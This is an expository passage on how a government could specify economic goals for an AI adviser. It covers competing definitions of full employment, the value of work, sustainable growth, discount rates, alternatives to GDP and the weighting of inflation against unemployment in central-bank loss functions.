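Most central banks instead think of full employment as the unemployment rate at which inflation is stable. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps developed this idea in the late 1960s. It rests on a Phillips curve, an equation that relates inflation to unemployment:

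π = πᵉ − β(u − u\*) + s

Here πᵉ is the inflation people expect, β is how strongly inflation responds to unemployment, and s is the effect of shocks such as a jump in oil prices. If people expect last year's inflation to continue and there is no shock, inflation stays the same when u equals u\*. It rises when u is lower and falls when u is higher. An economist can then work backwards from the change in inflation, Δπ, to an estimate of u\*:

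u\* = u + (Δπ − s)/β

Suppose unemployment is 4% and inflation rises by half a point over a year. If β is 0.5 and there was no shock, u\* is 5%. If β is 0.2, u\* is 6.5%. If oil prices caused the whole rise, u\* is 4%. Nobody can observe β or s directly, so the same data may fit all three estimates.

In 1997, Douglas Staiger, James Stock and Mark Watson found that a typical 95% confidence interval for u\* in the United States in 1990 ran from 5.1% to 7.7%. Under Taylor's rule, from the first section, the interest rate would differ by 2.6 percentage points between the two ends of that range.

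Officials have also made mistakes about u\* that look harmful. In January 2012 most Fed officials put the long-run unemployment rate between 5.2% and 6%. Unemployment then fell to 3.5% in 2019 with inflation still below 2%. If an AI adviser had treated 5.6% as full employment and kept unemployment there, more than three million people who had jobs in 2019 would have been out of work. By September 2025 the median Fed official's estimate was 4.2%.

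Recent evidence on inflation is mixed. The Los Angeles Times reports that inflation has been getting worse even as petrol prices have fallen, which suggests that unemployment is below u\*. But hourly wages rose only 3% over the year to November, the smallest gain in almost six years and less than the 3.7% rise in prices. If employers were competing for scarce workers, wages would probably rise faster.

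Michaillat and Saez (2024) avoid inflation altogether. They define full employment as the point at which the economy wastes the least labour. An unemployed person produces nothing, and in their model each vacancy also takes up one worker's time in recruiting. The waste is therefore u + v, where v is the vacancy rate. A government can't reduce both at once, because when unemployment falls, vacancies rise. This relation is the Beveridge curve, and it is roughly uv = A, with A constant. Substituting v = A/u, the quantity to minimise is u + A/u. Its slope is 1 − A/u², which is zero when u = √A, so:

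u\* = √(uv)

In October 2026 unemployment was 4.1% and the job openings rate was 4.6%, according to EdexLive's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October*. This gives √(4.1 × 4.6) = 4.3%, so unemployment was slightly too low by this standard. The official openings rate is a share of all jobs, filled and open, but using a share of the labour force gives the same answer after rounding.

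| Account of full employment | Test | United States, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beveridge | More vacancies than unemployed people | Yes, 1.1 to 1 |
| Stable inflation | u at the rate that keeps inflation steady | Unclear: prices suggest u is too low, wages do not |
| Michaillat and Saez | u = √(uv) | Slightly too tight: 4.1% against 4.3% |

Beveridge's test and this formula make the same comparison, because u is below √(uv) exactly when it is below v. Beveridge would have considered the October figures a success, whereas Michaillat and Saez would call them a small overshoot. They differ on values, since the formula treats one unemployed person and one vacancy as equally wasteful, and Beveridge denied that they were equally bad.

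A weight in the formula can represent this disagreement. If an unemployed person counts w times as much as a vacancy, the government should minimise wu + v, and the efficient unemployment rate becomes u\* = √(uv/w). If w is 2, the October data give a u\* of 3.1%, close to Beveridge's own figure, and the labour market was too weak. If w is 0.75, because unemployed people make some good use of their time at home, u\* is 5.0% and the labour market was much too tight. *Beveridgean Unemployment Gap* uses a more general formula that includes the cost of recruiting and the nonmonetary value of unemployment, and estimates that the efficient US rate was around 3% in the 1950s. An AI adviser could compute any of these rates instantly, but it would need somebody to supply w.

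### The legal goal

Congress also tried to define the goal in the Full Employment and Balanced Growth Act of 1978, usually called the Humphrey–Hawkins Act, which declared a right to useful paid work at fair pay for everyone able, willing and seeking to work. The Act set targets of 4% unemployment among people aged 16 and over and 3% among those aged 20 and over within five years, but unemployment averaged 9.6% in 1983. The overall rate has since met the 4% target at times, including in 2019 and in November 2026, but in October 2026 unemployment was 3.9% among adult men and 3.6% among adult women, both above the 3% target.

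The Act's text supports at least two accounts of full employment, and a lawyer or an AI system could defend either. Michaillat and Saez's reading fits a passage in which Congress complained that unemployment deprives the economy of "the full supply of goods and services". The Act also declares a right to a job at fair pay, which is closer to Beveridge's account.

The Fed's legal mandate mentions "maximum employment" without defining it, and Fed officials have changed their interpretation several times. In 2020 they called it a "broad-based and inclusive goal" and promised to respond to "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum level. Until then they had referred to "deviations", which could be in either direction. The loss function from the first section penalises deviations, but if only shortfalls matter, unemployment below u\* should carry no penalty.

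Officials removed both phrases in August 2025. In the revised statement, which the committee reaffirmed in January 2026, the Federal Reserve says that maximum employment "fosters broad-based economic opportunities", so breadth is now a benefit of the goal instead of part of it. It also says that employment may sometimes exceed officials' estimates of the maximum without necessarily threatening price stability. That sentence is a sensible response to the mistake of 2012, but it would be hard to turn into an objective for an adviser.

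An adviser's recommendations would depend on whether the goal covers unemployment within each group or only the overall rate. In October unemployment was 6.6% among Black Americans and 3.7% among white Americans, and a government could reach 4% overall without narrowing that gap. The Fed can't direct interest rates at a particular group of workers (Wong and Woods, 2026, *New Fed Chair Kevin Warsh isn't as focused on employment*). An adviser on taxes and spending could recommend policies for particular groups, so its government would need to say whether it wanted such policies.

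The emphasis changed again in June 2026, when the committee's statement after its first meeting under Kevin Warsh mentioned the dual mandate but did not name maximum employment. Claudia Sahm, a former Fed economist, complained to Wong and Woods that Warsh had never said how he thinks about the term. Warsh's monetary policy task forces should finish their work by the end of the year, according to *Fed Chairman Warsh names members of monetary policy task forces* (Mena and Buchwald, 2026). For now, whether employment is at its maximum is "a judgment call", as Fernando Martin told the St. Louis Fed.

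### What people want from employment

A government could choose between these definitions more easily if it knew what employment was for. Michaillat and Saez's account mostly concerns output. Many people want a job mainly for the income, which cash payments could provide. Korinek (2019) argues in *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that jobs also provide structure, status, meaning and social ties, which workers cannot buy separately. If he is right, replacing lost wages doesn't fully compensate someone for losing a job.

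Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley, Gregory Lane and Fatima Zahra tested this in refugee camps in Bangladesh, in an experiment published in 2022. They randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees, who had few chances of paid work, to a control group, a group that received a weekly cash payment, or a group that received the same value each week for doing a job. Employment raised psychosocial wellbeing substantially more than cash alone. In the employed group, 66% were willing to keep working temporarily for no pay.

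The cash and the wages were equal, so the result is good evidence that work can matter for reasons other than income. The setting limits how widely this applies. The refugees had little to do, so a job may have been worth more to them than to people with hobbies and friends nearby. The job was also temporary, and people may enjoy any job less after ten years.

A job guarantee in Austria provides evidence from a rich country. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, a village whose textile factory had closed. They found that unemployed people there borrowed fewer library books although they had more time to read. In 2020 the regional employment service began offering guaranteed jobs to long-term unemployed residents of Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. Participants first received training, then took either a subsidised job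 with a private employer or one created by the programme. They were free to refuse.

Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner evaluated the programme in three ways. They matched 62 participants in pairs and randomly chose one member of each pair to start a few months before the other. They also compared the whole town with a weighted average of similar towns, and participants with similar unemployed people elsewhere. Participants' income and security improved, as did their time structure, social contacts and sense of status. Kasy and Lehner found no effect on physical health. Long-term unemployment in the town fell sharply, and total unemployment fell by slightly less, so the programme did not simply take jobs from other residents.

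People who were still waiting for their job also reported greater wellbeing and status than similar people in other towns. The prospect of work had apparently helped them, so comparing early and late starters would understate the benefit. The experiment shows that a generous offer of work can help people who want it. But it was small, and nobody in it received the same money without a job, so the Rohingya experiment is better evidence that the work itself matters.

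### Compelled, pointless and shared work

A government could reach full employment by forcing people to work. The Soviet Union claimed to have abolished unemployment, and prosecuted people without an official job. In 1964 a Leningrad court sentenced the poet Joseph Brodsky to five years of exile and compulsory labour for "parasitism". Almost nobody who asks an AI adviser for full employment means this, so the goal should cover only work that people want.

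That helps less than one might hope, because what people want depends on their alternatives. Someone with no savings and no benefits may badly want a dangerous job. If the government raises benefits, fewer people will want that job, and the gap between the work people want and the work available will shrink even if no one is hired. The adviser would need a standard for how good a person's alternatives must be before accepting a job counts as a free choice.

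Pointless work is a harder case, because the worker may agree to it. John Maynard Keynes suggested in 1936, not entirely seriously, that the Treasury could bury bottles full of banknotes and let private firms dig them up. He thought building houses would be more sensible, but burying bottles would be better than nothing. The diggers would count as employed and would have an income and a reason to get up in the morning.

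People might not get much meaning from the jobs that full employment gives them. Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec paid students to build Lego figures, paying them less for each new figure. In one group the experimenter kept the finished figures, and in another he took them apart in front of the student. The first group built 10.6 figures on average and the second built 7.2, on the same pay scale. Tarani Chandola and Nan Zhang found in 2018 that unemployed British adults who moved into poor-quality jobs had more physical signs of chronic stress than those who stayed unemployed. They did not assign people to jobs at random, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the gap. Still, an adviser that counts every job equally could recommend jobs that leave people worse off.

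Sharing hours could reduce unemployment without creating more work. In the invented economy with subsidised childcare, a labour force of 700 works 24,400 hours in total. If they split the hours equally, each works just under 35 hours and unemployment is zero. But anyone who wanted 40 hours and the pay for them is now underemployed. Real workers also cannot easily replace each other. When France shortened its standard working week to 35 hours around 2000, local holiday laws softened the change in Alsace-Moselle. Matthieu Chemin and Etienne Wasmer compared that region with the rest of the country and found no sign that the shorter week had raised employment.

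Shared hours look better if the aim is wellbeing. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues followed more than 70,000 British adults between 2009 and 2018. Moving from no work to a job of up to eight hours a week was associated with a fall of about 30% in the risk of mental health problems, and longer hours brought no clear further benefit. People who choose such short jobs may be unusual. But if one day a week provides most of a job's psychological benefit, an economy could spread that benefit widely even if there were much less work to do.

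### When machines do most of the work

Official figures so far do not show mass unemployment caused by AI. Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics expects US job growth to slow in early 2027, partly because companies are using AI for work that people used to do, according to the Los Angeles Times. Investment in AI has also increased hiring in factories and construction. But an AI adviser that a government builds to last for decades might have to pursue full employment in an economy where machines do most of the work.

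The usual measures could fail badly there. Suppose only 200 of the 1,000 adults have jobs, four are looking for one, and employers have five vacancies. Unemployment is 2%. Vacancies outnumber jobseekers, which meets Beveridge's standard, and by Michaillat and Saez's formula the labour market is slightly too tight. Inflation could also be stable. An adviser that had only these figures could not tell whether the other 796 people were enjoying a long holiday on a good income or had stopped looking for work years ago and were living in poverty.

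Some people would respond by trying harder to keep everyone in work. If jobs provide things that money can't buy, a government could guarantee a job to anyone who wants one, as Gramatneusiedl did. Korinek argues that society can also steer technology towards tools that complement workers, since neither the pace nor the direction of innovation is fixed. There are also political reasons to keep people in work. *Labor Participation is an Alignment Risk* warns that a large fall in participation would weaken public institutions when a country most needed them to respond to dangerous AI. Workers can also strike, and governments that rely on taxing wages have a reason to care whether people are productive.

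The same essay gives a much weaker reason for full employment when it claims that each extra percentage point of unemployment raises deaths by about 2%. Christopher Ruhm found in 2000 that US death rates fell slightly when unemployment rose. Losing a job can still be dangerous for the person who loses it. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found that death rates among long-serving male workers rose by 50% to 100% in the year after a mass layoff. This supports protecting people who lose jobs more clearly than it supports targeting the total number of jobs.

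Others would replace the goal. Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs argued in 2022 that, as machines produce more income and labour becomes less valuable, society should gradually phase out work, starting with people who produce little and dislike their jobs. People who enjoy their work could continue for its own sake. In their view, the meaning people find in work doesn't by itself justify subsidising jobs, because workers already take it into account when they choose whether to work. There must be a further reason, such as that jobs benefit other people or that workers underestimate how much they would miss them. Korinek and Juelfs accept that such reasons may exist, but in the long run they would prefer society to find other ways to provide the benefits.

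Whether an AI economic adviser could serve human values and deliver full employment depends partly on why unemployment makes people unhappy. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb studied Germans who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement. Their daily lives changed little, since they had no job before or after, but they became considerably more satisfied. This suggests that much of the distress of unemployment comes from failing to do what society expects of people of working age. That expectation might fade if most adults stopped working, but nobody has observed a large modern society in which most people never work. Retired people have also usually worked for decades, and their neighbours respect them partly for that.

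A government doesn't have to settle this before it instructs an adviser. It could ask for an adequate income for every adult, employed or not, and separately for a decent job within reach of anyone who wants one. It would still have to set numbers for both goals, such as how much income is adequate and how long a person may have to wait for a job. But once nobody needs a job to live, the number of people who ask for one would be a much better guide to how much people value work itself.

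## Sustainable growth as a goal

Governments rarely pursue full employment alone. Goal 8 of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which every member state adopted in 2015, combines it with "sustained, inclusive and sustainable economic growth". Growth is measured by gross domestic product (GDP), and one of the goal's targets is at least 7% a year for the least developed countries. GDP is a tempting objective for an AI adviser because it is a single number that most governments already publish every quarter.

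### What GDP counts

GDP is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. "Final" means statisticians count a loaf of bread but not the flour the baker bought, since the price of the loaf already includes the cost of the flour. They value state schools and other public services mostly at cost, because nobody pays a market price for them.

GDP excludes unpaid care and housework. Suppose two neighbours each look after their own children. If each instead hires the other to do it for $30,000 a year, GDP rises by $60,000, though the children get about as much care as before. The subsidised childcare in the last section would raise GDP partly in this way, so an adviser that maximised growth would overestimate its benefits.

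GDP also leaves out damage to nature. A country that fells a forest adds the value of the timber to its GDP and deducts nothing for the lost trees. UN Secretary-General António Guterres complained about this in a speech printed in the Daily Tribune's *Bring the GDP Dashboard’s indicators to life* (2026), and added that GDP is the same whether income goes to billionaires or to the poor. The 2025 revision of the international accounting rules treats the depletion of natural resources as a cost, but deducts it from net domestic product, not GDP.

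These complaints are as old as the statistic. Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of US national income, warned Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred" from them, according to the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*. Growth still matters a great deal. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026), commissioned by Guterres, credits it with indirectly helping people live longer, lose fewer infants and get more schooling. But growth can hide large losses even where governments don't inflate the figures. In Eastern Africa, median GDP per head rose from $509 to $846 while an index of how intact its biodiversity is fell from 73% to 68%.

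### Two meanings of "sustainable"

To a finance ministry, growth is sustainable if it doesn't end in inflation or a debt crisis. The growth rate of an economy's capacity to produce is roughly the growth rate of its workforce plus that of output per worker. If the workforce grows by 0.5% a year and output per worker by 1.5%, demand can grow by about 2% a year indefinitely. If demand grows by 4% a year, firms will run out of spare workers and start raising prices.

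Public debt has a similar limit. Suppose a government owes 100% of GDP and pays 3% interest, while GDP grows by 4% a year before adjusting for inflation. Not counting interest, it can spend about 1% of GDP more than it raises in taxes and keep its debt at that level. If the interest rate rises to 6%, it must raise about 2% of GDP more than it spends to do the same.

To an environmental economist, growth is sustainable if it doesn't deplete what future generations will need. The growth of the cod fishery off Newfoundland met the finance ministry's test but not this one. After Canada took control of the waters out to 200 miles in 1977, its fleet expanded. The boats and processing plants employed people in towns with little other work, and the plentiful fish didn't cause inflation. But the fleet caught cod faster than they could breed. In 1992 the government closed the fishery, and about 30,000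 people lost their jobs. An adviser that pursued full employment and monitored only prices and debt might well have recommended expanding the fleet further.

Conversely, a government might borrow heavily in dollars to replace its coal plants with wind farms. Later generations would inherit cleaner air and useful equipment, but if interest rates rose before the wind farms had paid for themselves, the government could default. Guterres criticised the usual assessments of whether a country can sustain its debts, which consider its income but ignore its assets and what the loans paid for.

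### Total wealth or separate stocks

Economists have made the environmental meaning exact in two ways. **Weak sustainability** requires that a country's total wealth does not fall. Wealth here includes produced capital such as machines and roads (K), human capital such as health and skills (H), and natural capital such as forests and fisheries (N). Their combined value is called inclusive wealth:

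W = pₖK + pₕH + pₙN

Each p is a shadow price, an estimate of how much one more unit of that stock would add to people's wellbeing, now and in the future. Market prices won't do, because much of nature doesn't have one. Growth is weakly sustainable if, at fixed shadow prices,

pₖΔK + pₕΔH + pₙΔN ≥ 0

where Δ is the change over the year. If the population is growing, economists usually apply the test to wealth per head.

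Under this rule a country may use up its oil if it invests enough of the proceeds. Norway has put much of its oil money into a fund. The Pacific island of Nauru did the same with its phosphate income, but the fund lost most of the money, and by then mining had ruined most of the island.

**Strong sustainability** requires a country to keep certain natural stocks, each one separately, at or above a minimum level:

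Nᵢ ≥ minimumᵢ for every critical stock i

This is because machines can't replace these stocks and may be useless without them. As the economist Herman Daly pointed out, more fishing boats don't help once the fish are gone.

An adviser would have different instructions under the two rules. For example, an imaginary country has 50 units of forest, each with a shadow price of $1 billion, and needs 45 of them to protect its water supply. Its adviser is comparing three plans.

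| | Fell and invest | Fell and spend | Protect the forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Change in produced and human capital | +$14bn | +$1bn | +$2bn |
| Change in natural capital | −$10bn | −$10bn | 0 |
| Change in total wealth | +$4bn | −$9bn | +$2bn |
| Units of forest left | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Weakly sustainable | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strongly sustainable | No | No | Yes |

An adviser that maximised growth could not choose between the first two plans. An adviser that maximised total wealth would recommend felling the trees and investing the money. If an adviser had to keep 45 units of forest, it would recommend protecting the forest, or might look for a fourth plan that felled only five units.

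The weak rule is only as reliable as its shadow prices. If each unit of forest is really worth $1.5 billion, the first plan reduces total wealth by $1 billion and fails both tests. Estimates of the whole world's wealth have the same problem. Partha Dasgupta's 2021 review of the economics of biodiversity for the UK Treasury reported that, between 1992 and 2014, produced capital per head doubled, human capital per head rose by about 13% and natural capital per head fell by nearly 40%. If produced and natural capital each made up 20% of wealth at the start, total wealth per head rose by about 20%. If their shares were 10% and 60%, it fell by about 10%. The UN expert group worries about results like the first, and calls them a "sustainability mirage" when gains in other capital hide the destruction of nature.

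The strong rule avoids this problem but doesn't account for what people give up by following it. It would protect the forty-fifth unit of forest even if clearing it would make room for a poor region's only hospital. Somebody also has to decide which stocks are critical and how much of each is enough. Ecologists can estimate the point at which a fishery collapses, but how close a country should go to that point depends on how much risk people are willing to take.

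### How much the future counts

A shadow price includes benefits that a stock will provide long after today's ministers are dead, so whoever estimates it has to decide how much those benefits are worth now. Economists do this with a discount rate, r, which is the rate at which the value of future goods falls with each year of delay. The standard formula, named after the economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey, is:

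r = δ + ηg

- **g** is the yearly growth in consumption per head.
- **η** is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, someone twice as rich benefits half as much from an extra dollar. If η is 2, they benefit a quarter as much.
- **δ** is the rate of pure time preference, which is how much less wellbeing counts for each year of delay, simply because it comes later.

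The formula combines two reasons to value a later dollar less. After t years, pure time preference has reduced the weight on wellbeing to e^(−δt). People are also e^(gt) times as rich by then, so an extra dollar adds only e^(−ηgt) times as much wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives e^(−(δ + ηg)t), which is discounting at the rate δ + ηg. In *Discounting for climate change*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves warns that the usual derivation also assumes that everyone alive at the same time consumes the same amount.

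The best-known dispute about these numbers followed the Stern Review, a report on climate change that the economist Nicholas Stern wrote for the British government in 2006. Stern set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and g at 1.3%, so r was 1.4%. The American economist William Nordhaus had a baseline rate of 5.5%, according to the Cato Institute; a δ of 1.5%, an η of 2 and a g of 2% would produce it. (Greaves lists his rate as 5%, and other accounts put it nearer 6%.) Suppose a policy would prevent $1 million of damage in 100 years. Its value today is:

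- $1,000,000 ÷ 1.014¹⁰⁰ ≈ $249,000 at 1.4%
- $1,000,000 ÷ 1.055¹⁰⁰ ≈ $4,700 at 5.5%

A $50,000 flood barrier is well worth building at the first rate but a waste of money at the second. Nordhaus attributed his disagreement with Stern over climate policy mainly to the discount rate.

Pure time preference explains only part of the gap. If Stern had used a δ of 1.5% and kept his other numbers, r would have been 2.8% and the policy would have been worth about $63,000. The rest of the gap comes from η and g. Forecasters can estimate g, but η is partly an ethical choice too, because it can also express how much priority people want to give to the poor over the rich.

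With a δ of 1.5%, preventing one death now counts for as much as preventing more than four deaths a century from now. Stern thought people shouldn't count for less because they are born later, and he included the 0.1% only for the chance that humanity won't survive. The economist Kenneth Arrow had argued in 1999 that a δ of zero would require too much sacrifice from people alive today. He calculated that, on some plausible assumptions, they would have to save more than two thirds of their income for descendants who would probably be richer than they are. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review on the Economics*, defend discounting by arguing that people may reasonably care more about those closer to them, and they think most of the public would agree.

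There are decent answers to both. A higher η would also reduce the savings that Arrow calculated, without giving anyone less weight because of when they were born. And even if people may favour their own generation, as they may favour their own children, it doesn't follow that later lives are worth less. But neither these answers nor any measurement could refute the view that a government should put its own citizens first.

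Nordhaus wanted to avoid the ethical argument by taking r from investors' market returns. The philosopher John Broome (2025), in *Philosophy protects the climate*, objects that future generations have no say in those markets. In an earlier Scientific American article, *The Ethics of Climate Change*, Broome argued that saving and borrowing mostly reflect people's impatience, even about their own old age, rather than a considered view of what the future is worth.

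Market returns still matter because the government could invest the $50,000 instead of building the flood barrier. At 5.5%, it would have more than $10 million after a century, enough to pay for the damage ten times over. That is a good argument if somebody invests the money and nobody spends it in the meantime, which Nauru's experience makes hard to take for granted. It also assumes that money can make up for the damage. Money can pay to rebuild houses but can't bring back a species, so the argument works only where machines and money can replace nature, as weak sustainability assumes they can.

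An adviser could therefore forecast g and measure how much people discount the future in practice, but it could not discover from data how much they ought to. If ministers don't supply a δ, the adviser will still use one, perhaps hidden in a shadow price. A forest that provides $1 million worth of clean water every year for ever is worth about $71 million at a discount rate of 1.4% and $18 million at 5.5%. At the higher rate, replacing the forest with a $30 million factory looks like an increase in the country's wealth.

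Uncertainty about the rate is a reason to use a fairly low one for the distant future, as the economist Martin Weitzman argued. If 1.4% and 5.5% are equally likely, the average value of preventing the $1 million of damage is about $127,000, which corresponds to a single rate of 2.1%, well below the midpoint of 3.45%. British government guidance from 2003 also used lower rates for later years, falling to 1% after 300 years. Averaging is a sensible response to disagreement, but somebody still has to decide how much weight to give each rate.

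### Attempts to replace GDP

The UN has published the Human Development Index since 1990. It combines income, education and life expectancy with equal weights, which the expert group considers easy to explain but "essentially arbitrary". The group started work in May 2025 and published its final report a year later. It instead proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators to accompany GDP, close to half of them from the Sustainable Development Goals.

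The dashboard covers much of what GDP omits, including unpaid care, loneliness, income inequality and greenhouse gas emissions. It measures work more broadly than the official unemployment rate does, and it tracks several kinds of capital, although the indicators for natural capital still need a lot of development. Several figures arrive two to four years late, so an adviser that relied on them could spend most of a parliament responding to conditions under the previous government.

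The group's members could not agree on a headline number. The simplest candidate they discussed would adjust household income per head for inequality, but any such adjustment depends on how much people dislike inequality. Without a headline number, a dashboard can't show whether a country is better off when health improves and air quality gets worse. Governments disagree too, with some wanting no headline number, some wanting a few, and others wanting a single index (United Nations, 2026). Their talks resumed in November 2026 and should lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

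### Floors and ceilings for AI

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, propose a different goal for AI. They argue that AI developed in an economy geared to endless growth is likely to pursue growth too, at people's expense. They would instead have AI help everyone live within the "Doughnut", a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring is a set of social floors, such as minimum standards of health, education and employment, and its outer ring is a set of environmental ceilings, such as limits on carbon emissions and water use. AI would aim for enough of each thing rather than the most of any one. Exceeding one social floor could not make up for falling short of another, so the proposal extends the logic of strong sustainability to social goals.

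O'Neill and his co-authors would support this with shorter working hours, a job guarantee and limits on data centres' energy use. They also revive Lange's hope that computers could make economic planning practical, though they want the AI to offer a range of plans and the public to choose by direct vote.

Their account of the danger is weak at one step, because an AI company in a growing economy trains its models to be useful and profitable, and none has announced that it trains one to maximise GDP. The pursuit of profit is a better-founded worry, as the vending-machine simulation suggested. But a government could adopt the floors and ceilings for its economic adviser even if it rejected the rest of the argument.

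Defenders of growth developed most of their replies against earlier proposals of this kind. The most interesting comes from Tyler Cowen, who shares Stern's view that later people should count as much as present ones. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) he concludes that this makes growth more important, because its benefits compound. An economy that grows at 2% a year is about 7.2 times as large after a century, compared with 2.7 times at 1%. However, Cowen's measure of growth is broader than GDP because it includes leisure and the environment, and he would not allow a government to violate human rights to increase it.

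Growth also reduces poverty. Max Roser of Our World in Data calculated in 2021 that the world economy would have to grow about fivefold for global poverty, measured at $30 a day, to fall to Denmark's level. This is a strong argument against ending growth worldwide. But O'Neill and colleagues mainly criticise growth as a goal for rich countries, where they think extra income does little for wellbeing once people have met their needs. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers looked for such a threshold in 2013 and found none. In their data, doubling someone's income went with roughly the same gain in life satisfaction for the rich as for the poor. Doubling a high income takes far more money, however, so the same evidence supports giving priority to the poor.

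The environmental dispute is mostly about speed. Some rich countries have cut their carbon emissions while their economies grew, which defenders of growth take as proof that the two can go together. Jefim Vogel, one of O'Neill's co-authors, and Jason Hickel found in 2023 that 11 rich countries had done this, but at the rates achieved, those countries would need more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95%. Emissions could fall faster as clean energy gets cheaper. An adviser could also enforce a limit on emissions and let the economy grow as much as it can within that limit, which many defenders of growth would accept.

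Giving up growth would also make full employment harder. If output per hour rises by 1.5% a year and total output stays the same, the economy needs about 14% fewer hours of work after ten years. A country could share the remaining hours or guarantee jobs, as O'Neill and colleagues propose, but it would have to do so every year. France's experience with the 35-hour week suggests that sharing hours would not be easy. Public debt would be harder to manage too, because a growing economy makes old debts smaller relative to income.

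The floors and ceilings also give little guidance to a country that starts outside them. O'Neill and colleagues cite an assessment that humanity has already crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries, the limits within which scientists think Earth's natural systems stay safe. Billions of people also still lack essentials. No plan could fix all of this at once, so an adviser would need to know which problem to address first. In the paper's hypothetical example, AI improves health and education and relieves pressure on land, but reduces employment and equality and worsens climate change. The Doughnut would show these changes, but a government would still have to decide whether to accept them.

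## Weighing one economic goal against another

If one plan leads to both lower inflation and lower unemployment than another, an adviser can recommend it without knowing how much either goal matters. Ministers rarely need help with a choice that easy. When each plan does better on a different goal, a system that searches for the best score needs an exchange rate between the goals, which fixes how much of one is worth giving up for more of the other. In a central bank's loss function, the exchange rate depends on λ. With a u\* of 4%, the function is:

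L = (π − 2)² + λ(u − 4)²

Policy A leads to 2% inflation and 6% unemployment, and policy B to 4% inflation and 4.5% unemployment. With λ as the weight on unemployment, the loss is 4λ under A and 4 + 0.25λ under B, so A has the lower loss only if λ is below about 1.07. An adviser would recommend A with a λ of 1 but B with a λ of 1.1. In a labour force the size of the US one, the two policies differ by about 2.6 million jobs.

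The result also depends on squaring the misses. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Fed, complained in 1997 that academic economists do this because it is mathematically convenient, without thinking much about what it implies. If the adviser instead adds up the plain distances from target, the loss is 2λ under A and 2 + 0.5λ under B, so A has the lower loss when λ is below 1.33. A government with a λ of 1.2 would therefore get different advice from the two formulas.

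Using one consistent exchange rate between inflation and jobs helps a government avoid unnecessary inflation. Suppose it accepts half a point of extra inflation for 100,000 jobs in March, then in June turns down another 100,000 jobs that would have added only a fifth of a point. The opposite choices would have produced the same number of jobs with 0.3 points less inflation. A change in circumstances could justify the two decisions, but otherwise the extra inflation was avoidable. This argument supports having a consistent rate, but doesn't establish what that rate should be.

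A government could avoid setting exchange rates between its goals by ranking them strictly, but a lower goal might then never count. Inflation is almost never exactly on target, so if the Bank of England always put price stability first, employment would never count. Economists call someone with these preferences, who has a λ of zero, an "inflation nutter". The Bank of England Act 1998 seems to rank the goals this way, since it tells the Bank to maintain price stability and, "subject to that", to support growth and employment. But *The MPC's remit and trade-off management* (Harrison and Waldron, 2026), an analysis by Bank staff, concludes that the Bank's instructions imply a λ above zero.

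Limits like the Doughnut's floors and ceilings also imply exchange rates between goals. An adviser told to minimise unemployment while keeping inflation at or below 3% would treat a rise in inflation from 2% to 3% as harmless, and a rise from 3% to 3.1% as worse than any number of lost jobs. A strict limit makes sense for a fishery that could collapse, but an economy doesn't change abruptly when inflation passes 3%.

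### Who chooses λ now

In Britain the government sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates to meet it. Nobody gives the committee a value for λ. The government's instructions, called the remit, state that keeping inflation at the target after a shock may cause "undesirable volatility in output", so the committee may let inflation deviate temporarily. Alan Taylor, a committee member (not the Taylor of Taylor's rule), notes in *Getting the right directions* that the government made this trade-off more explicit in 2013. Harrison and Waldron liken the remit to an incomplete contract, which settles the main terms and leaves the rest to the committee's discretion.

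The public can learn something about λ when inflation is at least one percentage point away from the target. The governor then has to write an open letter to the Chancellor, the finance minister, explaining, among other things, what trade-off the committee has made between inflation and output. The Chancellor replies with a view on whether the balance is right. Anyone can then argue about the committee's priorities, though they have to infer λ from statements and past decisions.

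Alan Taylor came unusually close to putting a number on the choice in a speech in New York in March 2026, a few weeks after war in the Persian Gulf had disrupted oil and gas supplies. In the speech, *Stopping for gas* (Taylor, 2026), he listed the trade-off between output and inflation among the Bank of England's main challenges and compared the interest-rate path planned in February with a tighter one. According to *BOE communication challenges*, a commentary by the research firm Exante Data, the tighter path was better for someone who cared only about inflation, but the February path was better once λ, the weight on output, was slightly above 0.25. Bank staff think the committee has used a weight of about 0.25 in the past, so a member with typical priorities should have been roughly indifferent between the two paths.

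Taylor's λ is a weight on output instead of unemployment. By a common rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of unemployment goes with output about 2% further below its potential. Because the loss function squares both, a weight of 0.25 on output is equivalent to a weight of 0.25 × 2² = 1 on unemployment. That is just under the 1.07 at which policies A and B are equally good, so a committee with the Bank's usual priorities would choose A by a narrow margin. A 10% error in the estimate of λ could reverse the decision.

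Central bankers may also want a different λ for different shocks. Harrison and Waldron suggest a higher λ for the direct effect of higher energy prices on household bills, which fades before raising interest rates can do much about it, and a lower λ if inflation threatens to feed into wages and expectations. This is sensible advice for a person working with a simple model, but an adviser with a better model would already include the risk of entrenched inflation in its forecasts, so lowering λ for the same reason would count that risk twice.

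Congress gave the US Federal Reserve two goals but did not specify how much weight each should get. Fed staff have tried several weightings. The Federal Reserve's *Optimal-Control Monetary Policy in the FRB/US Model, Accessible Data* (2014) reports what happens in the Fed's main model when a computer searches for the interest rates that minimise a loss function. The staff ran it with equal weights on inflation and unemployment, then with a high weight on each in turn. They also varied the weight on keeping interest rates smooth, which is not part of the dual mandate. Policymakers regularly saw calculations of this type before meetings, according to a January 2015 staff memo that the Fed released in 2021.

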